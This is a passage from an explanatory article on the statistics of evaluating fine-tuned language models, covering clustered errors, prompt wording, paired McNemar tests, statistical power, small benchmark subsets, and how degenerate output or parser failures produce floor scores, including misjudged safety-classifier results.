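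Sharing a source matters less in some cases than in others. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and the correlation within repositories was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

### Too few clusters

The clustered formula estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the test, so it needs a good number of them. If the base model's 15 right answers had instead been three on each of the five passages, each passage's results would match the overall score exactly, and the clustered standard error would be zero. Five passages can easily have similar results by chance, and the formula would then underestimate how much passages vary in general.

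Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests with 3 to 100 questions. They drew an overall accuracy for the model and a setting for how much the clusters differ, then an accuracy for each cluster, and then the individual results. In small samples, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the overall accuracy less often than they should. Only a Bayesian method that models the clusters explicitly had the right coverage at every size. It weights many combinations of overall accuracy and cluster variation by how well they explain the number of right answers in each cluster. Like the Bayesian interval for independent items, this method had the advantage of assuming the same distributions that generated the data.

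Qiu's results on real answers show that coverage falls quickly as the number of clusters shrinks. Qiu used a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, a method closely related to the clustered standard error. On GSM-Symbolic, its nominal 95% intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ.

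Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot on other questions, or from other systems' published results on the same tasks, and multiplied the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). This restored coverage to 93–98% on the tests with few sources. It worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%. Someone testing a fine-tuned model on a few passages could estimate ρ from the base model's results on a larger set, although fine-tuning may have changed ρ.

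### The wording of the prompt

Evaluators also usually word the instructions the same way for every item. If that wording suits the model poorly, it lowers the whole score, and the evaluator can average out this effect only by testing several wordings, not by adding items or sampling more answers.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They took 500 examples from each benchmark and presented each example in five ways: paraphrased, with the instruction moved, with three solved examples, with a different output format, and with the task only implied. Moving the instruction had the clearest effect. In the five models they analysed most closely, placing it before the text instead of next to the question lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on both single-sentence classification tasks. On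 two reasoning benchmarks, the same change shifted accuracy by at most about six points in either direction.

The largest drop was on AG News, where Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. The task is to sort news articles into four topics, so guessing would score about 25%. A researcher who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model could not classify news at all.

Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the gap between the best and worst of four wordings was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Model size did not reliably predict the gap. These are small models, and one bad template can produce most of such a gap, so the figures are better as a warning than as an estimate of normal variation.

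Messing found much less sensitivity to wording on MMLU. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and all wording effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. But he had left out a fifth wording because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Wording may matter most when it affects whether the scorer can find an answer.

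Messing's paper also reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been in tests where language models rated the safety or political leaning of texts. In the safety test, the choice of rating model was the largest source of variance, and wording contributed less than 0.5%. The 53% to 70% range therefore doesn't apply to short answers that a program checks against a key.

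His MMLU experiment suggests that an evaluator with a fixed number of model calls should use them on new questions before repeating any. Asking each question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot. Under that plan, he asked new questions first and, once he had used all 200, asked them again in different words. At the larger budgets, these reworded repeats halved the error compared with stopping at one answer per question. An evaluator who has run out of prompts and wants to repeat them should therefore vary the wording, provided that every version keeps the same task and answer format.

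### When repeated sampling is the right choice

Repetition is more attractive when new prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs C times as much as one more answer, the number of answers per prompt that gives the most precision for the money is

m = √( C × E[σ_i²] / Var(x) )

In Miller's evenly spread case, the prediction variance is twice the data variance. If a new prompt costs as much as 50 answers, the best number of answers per prompt is √(2 × 50), or ten. If new prompts are nearly free, one answer per prompt is enough. Repeated sampling helps more when prediction noise is much larger than data noise, as Wang found in comparisons between similar models.

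Repeated sampling is also right when the claim concerns only the prompts in the test. A developer may want to know how often a model gives a dangerous answer to one particular request, or how well it does on a published exam. There is then no data noise, and the developer can make the result as precise as they like by collecting enough answers. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports a margin of ±1.85 points for a model that answered each problem from the 2024 AIME exam 32 times, for that fixed set. The paper also found that collecting a larger share of the answers on problems with less predictable results reduced the variance by 13% to 34% on average.

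The margin of error is much larger if the claim extends to other problems. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) had models answer the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME five times each and estimated how the models would do over 60 attempts. Their intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they included the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

Even for a fixed set of prompts, an evaluator needs a few repeats to measure how precise the score is, because a single answer to each prompt doesn't show whether the model would give the same answers again. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, considered 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them a second time, then used the disagreements between the paired runs to bound the error. In 15 of 16 model configurations,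 the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction of 31%.

Version B got none of its 20 prompts right. If it also failed all 20 on 50 attempts each, its average accuracy on those prompts would almost certainly be below 0.3%, which would rule out the possibility that it still solves them occasionally. But the upper limit on its true accuracy over all prompts of this kind would still be about 14%, because it might reliably solve one such prompt in eight, and the test might have included none of those.

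## How small a difference between two models can be detected?

The confidence intervals for the base model and version A overlap widely, but fine-tuning may still have had an effect. Separate intervals don't take into account that both models answered the same 20 prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt gives a more precise estimate of the difference, although it is still imprecise with only 20 prompts.

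### Why pairing helps

Suppose the 20 prompts happen to be harder than average. Both models then score lower than they should, and the difference between their scores hardly moves. In Miller's notation, the difference on item *i* is

d_i = (x_i,base − x_i,A) + (ε_i,base − ε_i,A)

Whatever makes an item hard for both models lowers both x values and drops out in the subtraction. The luck of the individual answers, ε, does not drop out, because one model's luck has nothing to do with the other's. The variance of the difference is therefore

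Var(d) = Var(s_base) + Var(s_A) − 2Cov(x_base, x_A)

An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term, the covariance. This term is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same items, as most pairs of models do. In Miller's example, where the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5 and chance does not affect the results, pairing cuts the variance by a third. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each item.

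For right-or-wrong items, call the share of items that the fine-tuned model loses b and the share that it gains c. Each difference is then 1, −1 or 0, and the paired standard error is

SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/N)

Suppose version A lost four items and gained one, so b is 20% and c is 5%. The paired standard error is 10.7 points, and the unpaired one is 14.6. The usual 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 36 points to a gain of 6 with pairing, and from a loss of 44 to a gain of 14 without it.

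Pairing doesn't reduce the standard error for version B, which stays at 9.7 points. Version B fails every item, so its scores don't vary from item to item and their covariance with the base model's scores is zero. This hardly matters, because the 75-point fall is much larger than the standard error.

Wang found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the ordinary standard error of a single model's score, so the ordinary one can serve as a quick estimate when nobody has published the item-level results. For the base model, this estimate is 9.7 points, close to the 10.7 calculated for version A.

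### The exact McNemar test

The normal approximation is as unreliable for small differences as it is for single scores. McNemar's test (1947) has an exact version that does not use this approximation. The test uses only the items that one model solves and the other fails, because items that both solve or both fail are no evidence that either model is better.

If fine-tuning left true accuracy unchanged, an item whose result changed is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With n changed items, of which k went in the rarer direction, the two-sided p-value is

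p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to pick j items out of n. This is the probability of a split at least this uneven if only chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

Version B lost 15 items and gained none, so p is 2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006. Version A lost four and gained one, so p is 2 × (1 + 5)/32, or about 0.38. A net loss of three items can never be significant, because even three losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.25.

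Five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so a significant result requires at least six. Each item that changes in the other direction raises that minimum.

| Items gained | Fewest items lost for p < 0.05 | p-value | Fall in the score on 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 30 points |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 35 points |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 40 points |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 45 points |

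A fall of less than 30 points on 20 prompts therefore cannot be significant. A test this small can detect a collapse in the score, but it will miss a moderate decline.

The test also can't identify the cause of a crash. It uses only the counts, so Version B's p-value would be the same whether the model produced gibberish or had lost the knowledge.

Even that p-value depends on the items being independent. Suppose again that the 20 prompts are four questions on each of five passages, and that the base model got 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0 of them right. Version B would then have done worse on four passages and better on none. If the questions on a passage are answered right or wrong together, the evidence is four changes in one direction, and p is 0.125.

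More comparisons also produce more false positives. A researcher who tests 40 checkpoints on five abilities makes 200 comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05 up to ten of them would be significant by chance on average. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.00025, which requires at least 13 changes in the same direction, so Version B's 15 would still be significant.

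*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that runs these tests, using the exact McNemar calculation for fewer than 25 changed items and an approximation otherwise. As a demonstration, Chandrahas compared the published MMLU scores of every pair among nine models from 2024 and earlier. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although MMLU has 14,042 questions. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Pairing the items might have separated some of these models, but Chandrahas had only their average scores.

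### How many items a given decline requires

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The required number of items follows from two conditions. To be significant, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true difference, δ, and lies above δ − 0.84 SE in 80% of tests. The test therefore has 80% power when

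δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so δ = 2.80 SE

Writing the standard error as √(v/N), where v is the variance of a single item's difference, and solving for N gives

N = 7.85 × v/δ²

Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's true accuracy from 75% to 65%. In an unpaired comparison, v is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.415, and δ² is 0.01, so each model needs about 325 items. In a paired comparison where 15% of all items change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right, v is 0.20 − 0.01, or 0.19, so about 150 items are enough. The exact McNemar test is slightly more conservative than the normal approximation and needs somewhat more items.

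The number of items needed for a paired comparison depends heavily on what share of them switch between right and wrong. If the model lost 10% of items and gained none, detecting the same ten-point fall would take only about 70 items. If it lost 20% and gained 10%, it would take about 230. An evaluator can estimate these shares from a pilot on other items.

The next table gives the smallest fall from 75% that a test detects with 80% power. The paired column assumes that, on 5% of all items, the original model is wrong and the fine-tuned model is right.

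| Items (N) | Unpaired, points | Paired, points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| 300 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The approximation behind this table breaks down at 20 items, but the most favourable case, in which the fine-tuned model never gains an item, can be calculated exactly. The model must then lose at least six of the 20 items for the test to detect a drop, and the chance of that reaches 80% only when the true loss is about 37 points. If the true loss is ten points, with 15% of items lost and 5% gained, a 20-item test detects it about 3% of the time.

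Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise, which makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Wang gives similar figures for the 164 problems of HumanEval. If a model scores about 50%, an observed difference must be at least 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired comparison, and 2 to 4 in a paired comparison of averaged answers. A true difference must be about 1.4 times as large as these thresholds to be detected with 80% power.

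Wang also applied the method during training. In a paired comparison with one answer per task, two runs from the same checkpoint differed by only 1.7 standard errors on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When he averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. This averaging suits a slow decline but would blur a sudden drop.

### Weak tests exaggerate what they find

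Tests with low power miss real changes and tend to exaggerate the ones they detect. In the earlier example of a fall from 75% to 65%, a test on 50 paired items has a standard error of about 6 points, so only an observed fall of 12 points or more is significant. About 37% of tests show a fall that large, and the falls in those tests average about 16 points. On 20 prompts, the few tests that detect the ten-point fall all show a fall of at least 30 points. If researchers report only the significant results, readers will mistake a moderate decline for something close to a collapse.

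*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one, the two models agree on 90% of items, and the test has 500 items. The chance of finding a statistically significant difference, called the test's power, is about 25%, and the significant results overstate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1. When power is very low, a significant result can even favor the worse model.

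Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, at the time a standard collection of language-understanding tests. On its film-review test, SST-2, which has 1,821 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point for the comparison to have 80% power. The improvements claimed in papers averaged 0.6 points. On WNLI, which has 147 items, the required difference was 5.3 points and the average claimed improvement was 1.7. By their estimate, only 46% of the claimed improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power. They recommend calculating power before running a test, using assumptions from other data. Calculating it afterwards from the observed difference adds no information, because the result only restates the p-value.

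People who check a fine-tuned model for damage usually hope to find none, and a test with low power will often find none even when damage exists. A test that detects a ten-point fall 3% of the time will find "no significant change" the other 97% of the time. Version A's result (p = 0.38) is compatible with both no change and a loss of 36 points. To support a claim that an ability survived, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter, or an equivalence test, which checks whether the change is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

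The model fine-tuned to write FORM code, for example, solved one fewer HumanEval problem than its base model. If the two models differ about as much as the typical pair in Wang's data, a true loss of 8 points would still be consistent with that result.

### Can better items replace more items?

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator draws items at random. A large benchmark has many pairs of items where models that solve one nearly always solve the other. A well-chosen set of 50 items could cover the benchmark more evenly than a random 50, and several methods try to find such a set.

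*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that starts from the results of at least ten other models, called source models, on the whole benchmark. For every pair of items, the method measures how strongly the source models' confidence in the right answer on one item correlates with their confidence in the right answer on the other. It then groups highly correlated items and picks the most central item from each group. A new model answers only these central items, and its result on each is weighted by the size of that item's group.

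Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six classification tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. Using up to 30 items, it ranked the models more accurately than random choice in 29 of 30 settings. On SST-2, three anchor items identified the better of two random models 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random items. The advantage shrinks as the set grows, and in 19 of the 30 settings random choice matched it before the set reached 100 items.

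The method in Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, comes from item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university exams. It assumes that model *l* solves item *i* with probability

p_il = 1/(1 + exp(−α_i·θ_l + β_i))

Here θ_l is a short list of numbers for the model's abilities, α_i describes how much the item depends on each ability, and a higher β_i means a harder item. The method estimates all of these from the source models' results, groups items with similar values of α and β, and picks the item nearest the centre of each group. An extended version also uses the formula to predict the new model's results on the items it was not tested on. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the estimated scores were within about 2 points of the scores on the full benchmark on average.

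An average error of 2 points doesn't show whether a small test can tell two similar models apart. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore introduced the minimum detectable ability difference. This is the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a small set of items ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They calculated it from hundreds of models' published results, repeating the selection with different random splits of the models and questions. These are their figures for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with about 12,000 questions, after 50 repetitions:

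| Method | 50 items, points | 100 items, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Anchor Points led random choice by 2.2 points with 50 items and by 0.8 with 100. Most of the figures have margins of error above one point, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. With about 250 items or more, random choice was competitive on the larger benchmarks. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points did worst, partly because nearly half of its groups contained a single item while a few were very large.

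Ranking two models correctly is much easier than finding a significant difference between them, since a coin toss gets the ranking right half the time. A correct ranking in 80% of tests requires a true difference of 0.84 standard errors, while 80% power requires 2.80, assuming normally distributed errors. Multiplying the 6.3 points for 50 random items by 2.80/0.84 gives about 21 points, close to the 20.3 in the earlier table for paired comparisons. The 6.3-point figure therefore doesn't mean that 50 items can establish a six-point decline.

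Small sets are also worst at separating similar models, as a base model and its fine-tuned version often are. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each. With 25 items from MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably rank two models that differed by less than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were that close.

Harder items don't necessarily provide more information. Wang points out that solving an important open problem would be convincing with a sample of one, but nearly every model would fail, and we would learn almost nothing from the failure. Hard items are even less useful for detecting damage, because a model can't get worse on an item it already failed.

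Items that the base model solves reliably are better for finding losses, but selecting them can make an unchanged model look worse. If a researcher keeps only the 15 items that the base model got right and runs the fine-tuned model on those, any change can only be a loss. An unchanged model that solves each of these items three times in four would fail six or more of them about 15% of the time. To correct for this, the researcher can run the base model on the selected items again and compare the fine-tuned model with that second run. Any conclusion then applies only to items of this kind.

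### Do items chosen on healthy models suit a damaged one?

Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks both assume that a new model's successes and failures follow the same pattern as those of the source models, but damage from fine-tuning could break that pattern. If training on medical questions makes a model worse at arithmetic but not at history, an item that used to represent both subjects no longer does. The item weights can make the resulting error larger. In the three-item set for SST-2, two items carried 47% and 48% of the weight, so a change on either one could move the score by almost half the scale.

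There seems to be no direct test of these methods on models known to have been damaged by fine-tuning. The closest evidence is from Polo and colleagues, who tested 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance. Choosing items by the source models' raw pattern of right and wrong answers worked clearly worse on these models than on ordinary ones, while choosing them by item response theory worked only slightly worse. This is encouraging for tinyBenchmarks, but fine-tuning may not have damaged these specialised models.

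However, performance estimates can be less accurate for unusual models. In a separate test on 99 models, the error of tinyBenchmarks stayed within 4 points for all but one, which had an extremely low score. Polo and colleagues also expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, a pattern that uneven damage could plausibly produce. Vivek and colleagues report that their correlations did not hold for some outlying models. *ProEval* (2026), which uses other models' results to estimate a new model's performance, had the same difficulty with outliers.

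The method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) predicts full scores more accurately than earlier methods, except when data are very scarce. Like them, it learns from other models' results. The theory in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) of how well small subsets work explicitly excludes models that, like version B, get every item wrong.

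Almost any set of items would reveal a total collapse, as in version B. Partial damage is the main worry, because a selected set can overstate the loss or miss it. Random items avoid this bias because their expected score equals the model's score on the full benchmark, whichever items it fails.

Random choice can also be more accurate for healthy models. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, estimated scores on a set of 295 tasks from 32 of them. Selection inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, compared with 6.0 for random choice. Drawing tasks at random within bands of difficulty reduced the error to 5.1, and the best selection method had an error of 4.4. The comparison covered only nine models, so the order of the methods could easily change.

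Someone checking a model for damage has little reason to risk using a selected set of items. Detecting a ten-point fall takes around 150 paired items, and at that size careful selection has lost most of its advantage. The selection methods also need many other models' results on the full set of items, and those results don't exist for twenty prompts that a researcher has just written.

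## How does broken output produce a floor score?

Broken output can explain version B's score of zero, though chance cannot. A scorer normally marks an item as failed when it recognises no answer in the response, so if fine-tuning has broken all 20 responses, the score is zero regardless of what the model can still do.

### Six routes to the floor

Many broken models get stuck in a loop. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model six times, each time on text from the previous version, and asked every version for pieces of at least 3,000 words. One essay from the sixth version, about kindness from strangers, gets through eight sections and then alternates between the same two paragraphs until it hits the length limit. A model that loops like this never gives an answer on a test that expects one at the end of the response.

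Loops can also be much shorter. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen topic, such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They asked several such models which letter in "Challenger" is the first to repeat. The answer is L. One model replied "in the Answer Answer Answer Answer" and kept repeating itself. Another produced gibberish, a list of letter positions that included "the 1st and the 4th, 2nd and the 5th".

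This kind of damage may affect only some prompts. A model trained with the same method and data as the one that repeated "Answer" still got 84% of general-knowledge questions right, down from 86% before unlearning. A model could fail all twenty prompts on one topic but otherwise work fairly well.

A model ends a response by producing a special end marker. If fine-tuning makes that marker the most probable first token, the model returns an empty reply.

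A model trained on one-word answers can learn to answer everything with one word. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned a Llama model on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. When they then gave it a prompt in which the user claims to have murdered a friend and wants a guide to destroying the evidence, the model replied "FALSE".

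Degenerate output is text that is not a real attempt at an answer, such as loops, gibberish, empty replies and fixed tokens. A good answer can also score zero if the parser, the program that extracts the answer, does not accept its form. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) used a scorer that accepted a response only if it began with the expected option. On the English version of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, Mistral 7B began 91% of its responses some other way and scored 4.8%. A second language model, which judged only the meaning, marked 67.8% of the same responses correct.

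A model may also answer every multiple-choice item with the same letter, such as C. The parser can read these answers, and some are correct by chance.

### What each scoring method gives

For each fault, the table shows a sample reply to the earlier question about the train journey and the score a model would get if it had that fault on every item. The correct answer is 155 minutes, and the parser takes the last number in the response. The column for option likelihoods assumes a version of the test with four options per item and the correct letters spread evenly.

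| Fault | Sample reply | Exact match | Option likelihoods | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | "The train leaves at 14:10. The train leaves at 14:10. The train…" | 0% | about 25% or more | 0% |
| Gibberish | "platform of 16 the the minus arrival green" | 0% | about 25% or more | 0% |
| Empty reply | (nothing) | 0% | about 25% or more | 0% |
| Fixed token | "FALSE" | 0% | about 25% or more | 0% |
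| Right answer, wrong form | "Two hours and thirty-five minutes" | 0% | unaffected | close to 100% |
| Same letter | "C" | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The looping reply contains numbers, so the parser would extract 10 from it and record an ordinary wrong answer. A log with no parser failures can therefore still come from a model that produces only loops.

With option likelihoods, the software appends each option to the prompt in turn and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Every item therefore gets an answer, even though the model writes no reply. If those probabilities are no longer related to the question, the model scores about 25% on four-option items. It can score much higher if it still gives the right options the highest probability and fails only when it has to write a reply.

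The same broken model can therefore get 0% on a free-form arithmetic test and 25% on a four-option science test. Both scores are at the floor, so the difference between them is not evidence that the model lost all of its arithmetic but kept some of its science.

The 25% also depends on how often each letter is the correct answer. If C is correct on 8 of 20 items, a model that always ranks C highest scores 40%, which could be mistaken for a partial loss. When the model writes out its choice instead, the floor can be anywhere between 0% and 25%. If the parser finds a letter in half of the responses, those letters are random, and the evaluator counts the other half as wrong, the expected score is 12.5%.

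Option likelihoods lower the scores of healthy models, even though they may seem safer for testing a damaged one. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models with option likelihoods and also by letting them reason and then state an answer. The average MMLU score was 62.0% with stated answers and 39.9% with option likelihoods. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, the average was 31.8% with stated answers and 25.9% with option likelihoods, which is almost at the 25% floor. A researcher who tested the base model with stated answers and version B with option likelihoods could therefore find a 22-point fall on MMLU even if version B were undamaged.

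A learned answer format can also lower scores by stopping the model from writing out its steps. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told the models to reply with only the final answer, the average score on GSM8K word problems fell from 73.6% to 43.1%. Fine-tuning on one-token answers could plausibly have a similar effect, since the model would have to do the whole calculation before its first token.

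### How far a model judge helps

A model judge gives credit for right answers in the wrong form, so its scores can be much higher than exact-match scores. Bhowmik and colleagues compared ten models on nine English tests. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, averaged 45.8% by exact match, the second-lowest of the ten, and 93.5% by the judge, the highest. In an earlier draft, they concluded that Mistral 7B was consistently weak, but they withdrew the claim after counting its format errors.

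Bhowmik and colleagues' judge was instead too strict on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Seven models scored between 58% and 91% by exact match but only 35% to 42% by the judge, although five of the seven made almost no format errors. The researchers suspect that the judge rejected bare option labels because the reference answer was a full sentence. Fine-tuned models that have learned to answer tersely could have correct answers marked wrong for the same reason.

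A judge model that is too weak can also mislabel responses. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a large model to label responses as right or wrong, and human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the labels they checked. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters matched those labels only 50% of the time. An ordinary parser matched 89% of them, and a judge with 14 billion parameters matched 99%.

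### A safety judge faced with single letters

Vishnubhotla and colleagues show how badly an automated judge can misread degenerate output. To test whether harmless fine-tuning makes models less safe, they fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets: ARC, BoolQ, GSM8K, a set of science questions with worked answers, and Alpaca's general instructions. They used four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either two types of layer or all linear layers. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the training data), and they tested the model after every epoch, giving 400 checkpoints.

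Each checkpoint answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from four safety benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content, then classified the responses. The table gives the share it labeled harmful, before fine-tuning and for the most accurate checkpoint on each of two tasks.

| Model | Before | After ARC | After BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
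| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

After training on ARC, the larger Qwen model's harm rate appeared to rise fivefold. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses and found that training on ARC and BoolQ had taught models to answer even safety questions with single characters or words. Every answer in the ARC training data is one token long. One Qwen 4B checkpoint trained on ARC gave largely single-character replies, and Llama Guard classified many of them as unsafe.

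A single-letter reply doesn't help someone who wants to poison a teacher. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard misclassified a lack of capability as a lack of safety, probably because such replies were unlike anything in its training data. A few one-word replies may be unsafe, such as "True" in response to a prejudiced question, but that can't explain many of the unsafe verdicts on replies to requests for instructions.

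These models could still do the task they were fine-tuned on. Qwen 4B's accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87%, and a developer who chose the checkpoint by accuracy would have picked one whose harm rate had risen to 48.7%. After fine-tuning on BoolQ, which like ARC trains the model to give very short answers, Qwen 4B's harm rate fell to 5.2%. This suggests that a judge-based harm rate has no fixed floor for degenerate output.

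The same confusion can make a remedy look more effective than it is. SafeLoRA changes a LoRA update after training by projecting parts of it onto the directions in the weights that separate a safety-trained model from the same model without safety training. It reduced the harm rate of Qwen 4B after training on ARC from 48.7% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy by one point. But SafeLoRA also made responses more coherent after training on ARC and BoolQ, so part of the apparent gain in safety probably comes from replies becoming coherent enough to judge.

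### How often parsers fail on healthy models

A 100% parsing failure rate for version B is hard to interpret without knowing how often parsing fails on undamaged models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instructed 36 models to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. On ARC-Challenge, the parser failed on less than 1% of responses from 29 models and on 3% to 8% from five more. For the other two, it failed on 97.6% of responses from EuroLLM 1.7B and 98.4% from the 135-million-parameter SmolLM. The 9-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM had no failures.

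Larger models usually follow the format better, but not always. Llama-3 70B had no parser failures on ARC-Challenge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the parser failed on 92% of its outputs, compared with 18.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On two years of AIME problems, also from a competition, the parser failed on all of the larger model's outputs, so it would have scored zero whatever its answers were. Some of its solutions may have reached the 2,048-token limit before giving a final answer.

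*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found a similar failure that depended on the language. The evaluators told models to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, a typesetting command. Extraction failed on 13% of Gemma-3-4B's English answers and 98% of its Korean answers. After the evaluators improved the rules for recognising unboxed Korean answers, the failure rate fell to 1.1%. Another table in the paper lists 43.4% of this model's Korean responses as unparsed, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

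Some responses still failed to parse after the repair, mostly because of the models' output. The evaluators read 160 of these responses, drawn from all the models, and found a valid answer in only two. The rest contained irrelevant explanations, repeated the answer choices or gave no answer. A parser can therefore cause most of a very high failure rate even if the failures left after it is repaired come mostly from the model.

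Even a parser that extracts something from every response can produce a badly wrong score. On multiple-choice tests, the rule-based scorer underestimated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, only half a point of which came from responses it could not parse. The rest came from extracted text that did not match the key. So using a model judge only when the parser fails does not help much. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments with a small judge they had trained, this raised agreement with the correct labels on multiple-choice tests from 88.8% to 90.5%. Using the judge on every response raised it to 97.7%.

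The natural comparison for version B is the base model, run with the same prompts and parser. If the parser reads all 20 of the base model's responses and none of version B's, fine-tuning has changed the output. It should be obvious from the responses whether version B has switched formats or stopped answering.

### Detecting degenerate output

No automatic check is as good as reading the responses, and reading 20 takes only a few minutes. But an evaluator who tests many checkpoints has thousands of responses and needs a way to decide which ones to read.

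| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated 4-grams | Word-for-word loops | Gibberish, very short replies, loops that keep changing a few words |
| Compression or entropy rate | Long repeated passages | Gibberish, short replies |
| Termination reason | Loops that run to the token limit | Anything that ends normally |
| Most common reply across prompts | Fixed tokens, empty replies, the same letter every time | Loops and gibberish that differ from prompt to prompt |
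| Coherence judge | Most loops and gibberish | Terse replies that it misreads, faults in parts it does not read |

A 4-gram is a sequence of four words, and the check counts how many 4-grams in a response have already occurred in it. If a 200-word reply repeats one ten-word sentence throughout, it contains 197 4-grams, of which 187, or 95%, are repeats. Tables, code and step-by-step arithmetic also repeat themselves, so a high rate does not prove a fault. A reply of "C" contains no 4-grams, so it passes. Peleg and colleagues used a related measure, the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, on 500 general prompts. This entropy falls when a few sequences dominate.

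Compression programs such as gzip shorten a text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a loop compresses very well. The entropy rate that Mitchell used is based on a similar idea. For every position *i* in a text of n words, it finds the length Λ_i of the shortest sequence starting there that has not occurred before that position. In "the train leaves at noon and the train leaves late", the sequence from the second "the" is new only once it includes "late", so Λ is 4. The estimate, in bits per word, is

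H = n log₂ n / Σ Λ_i

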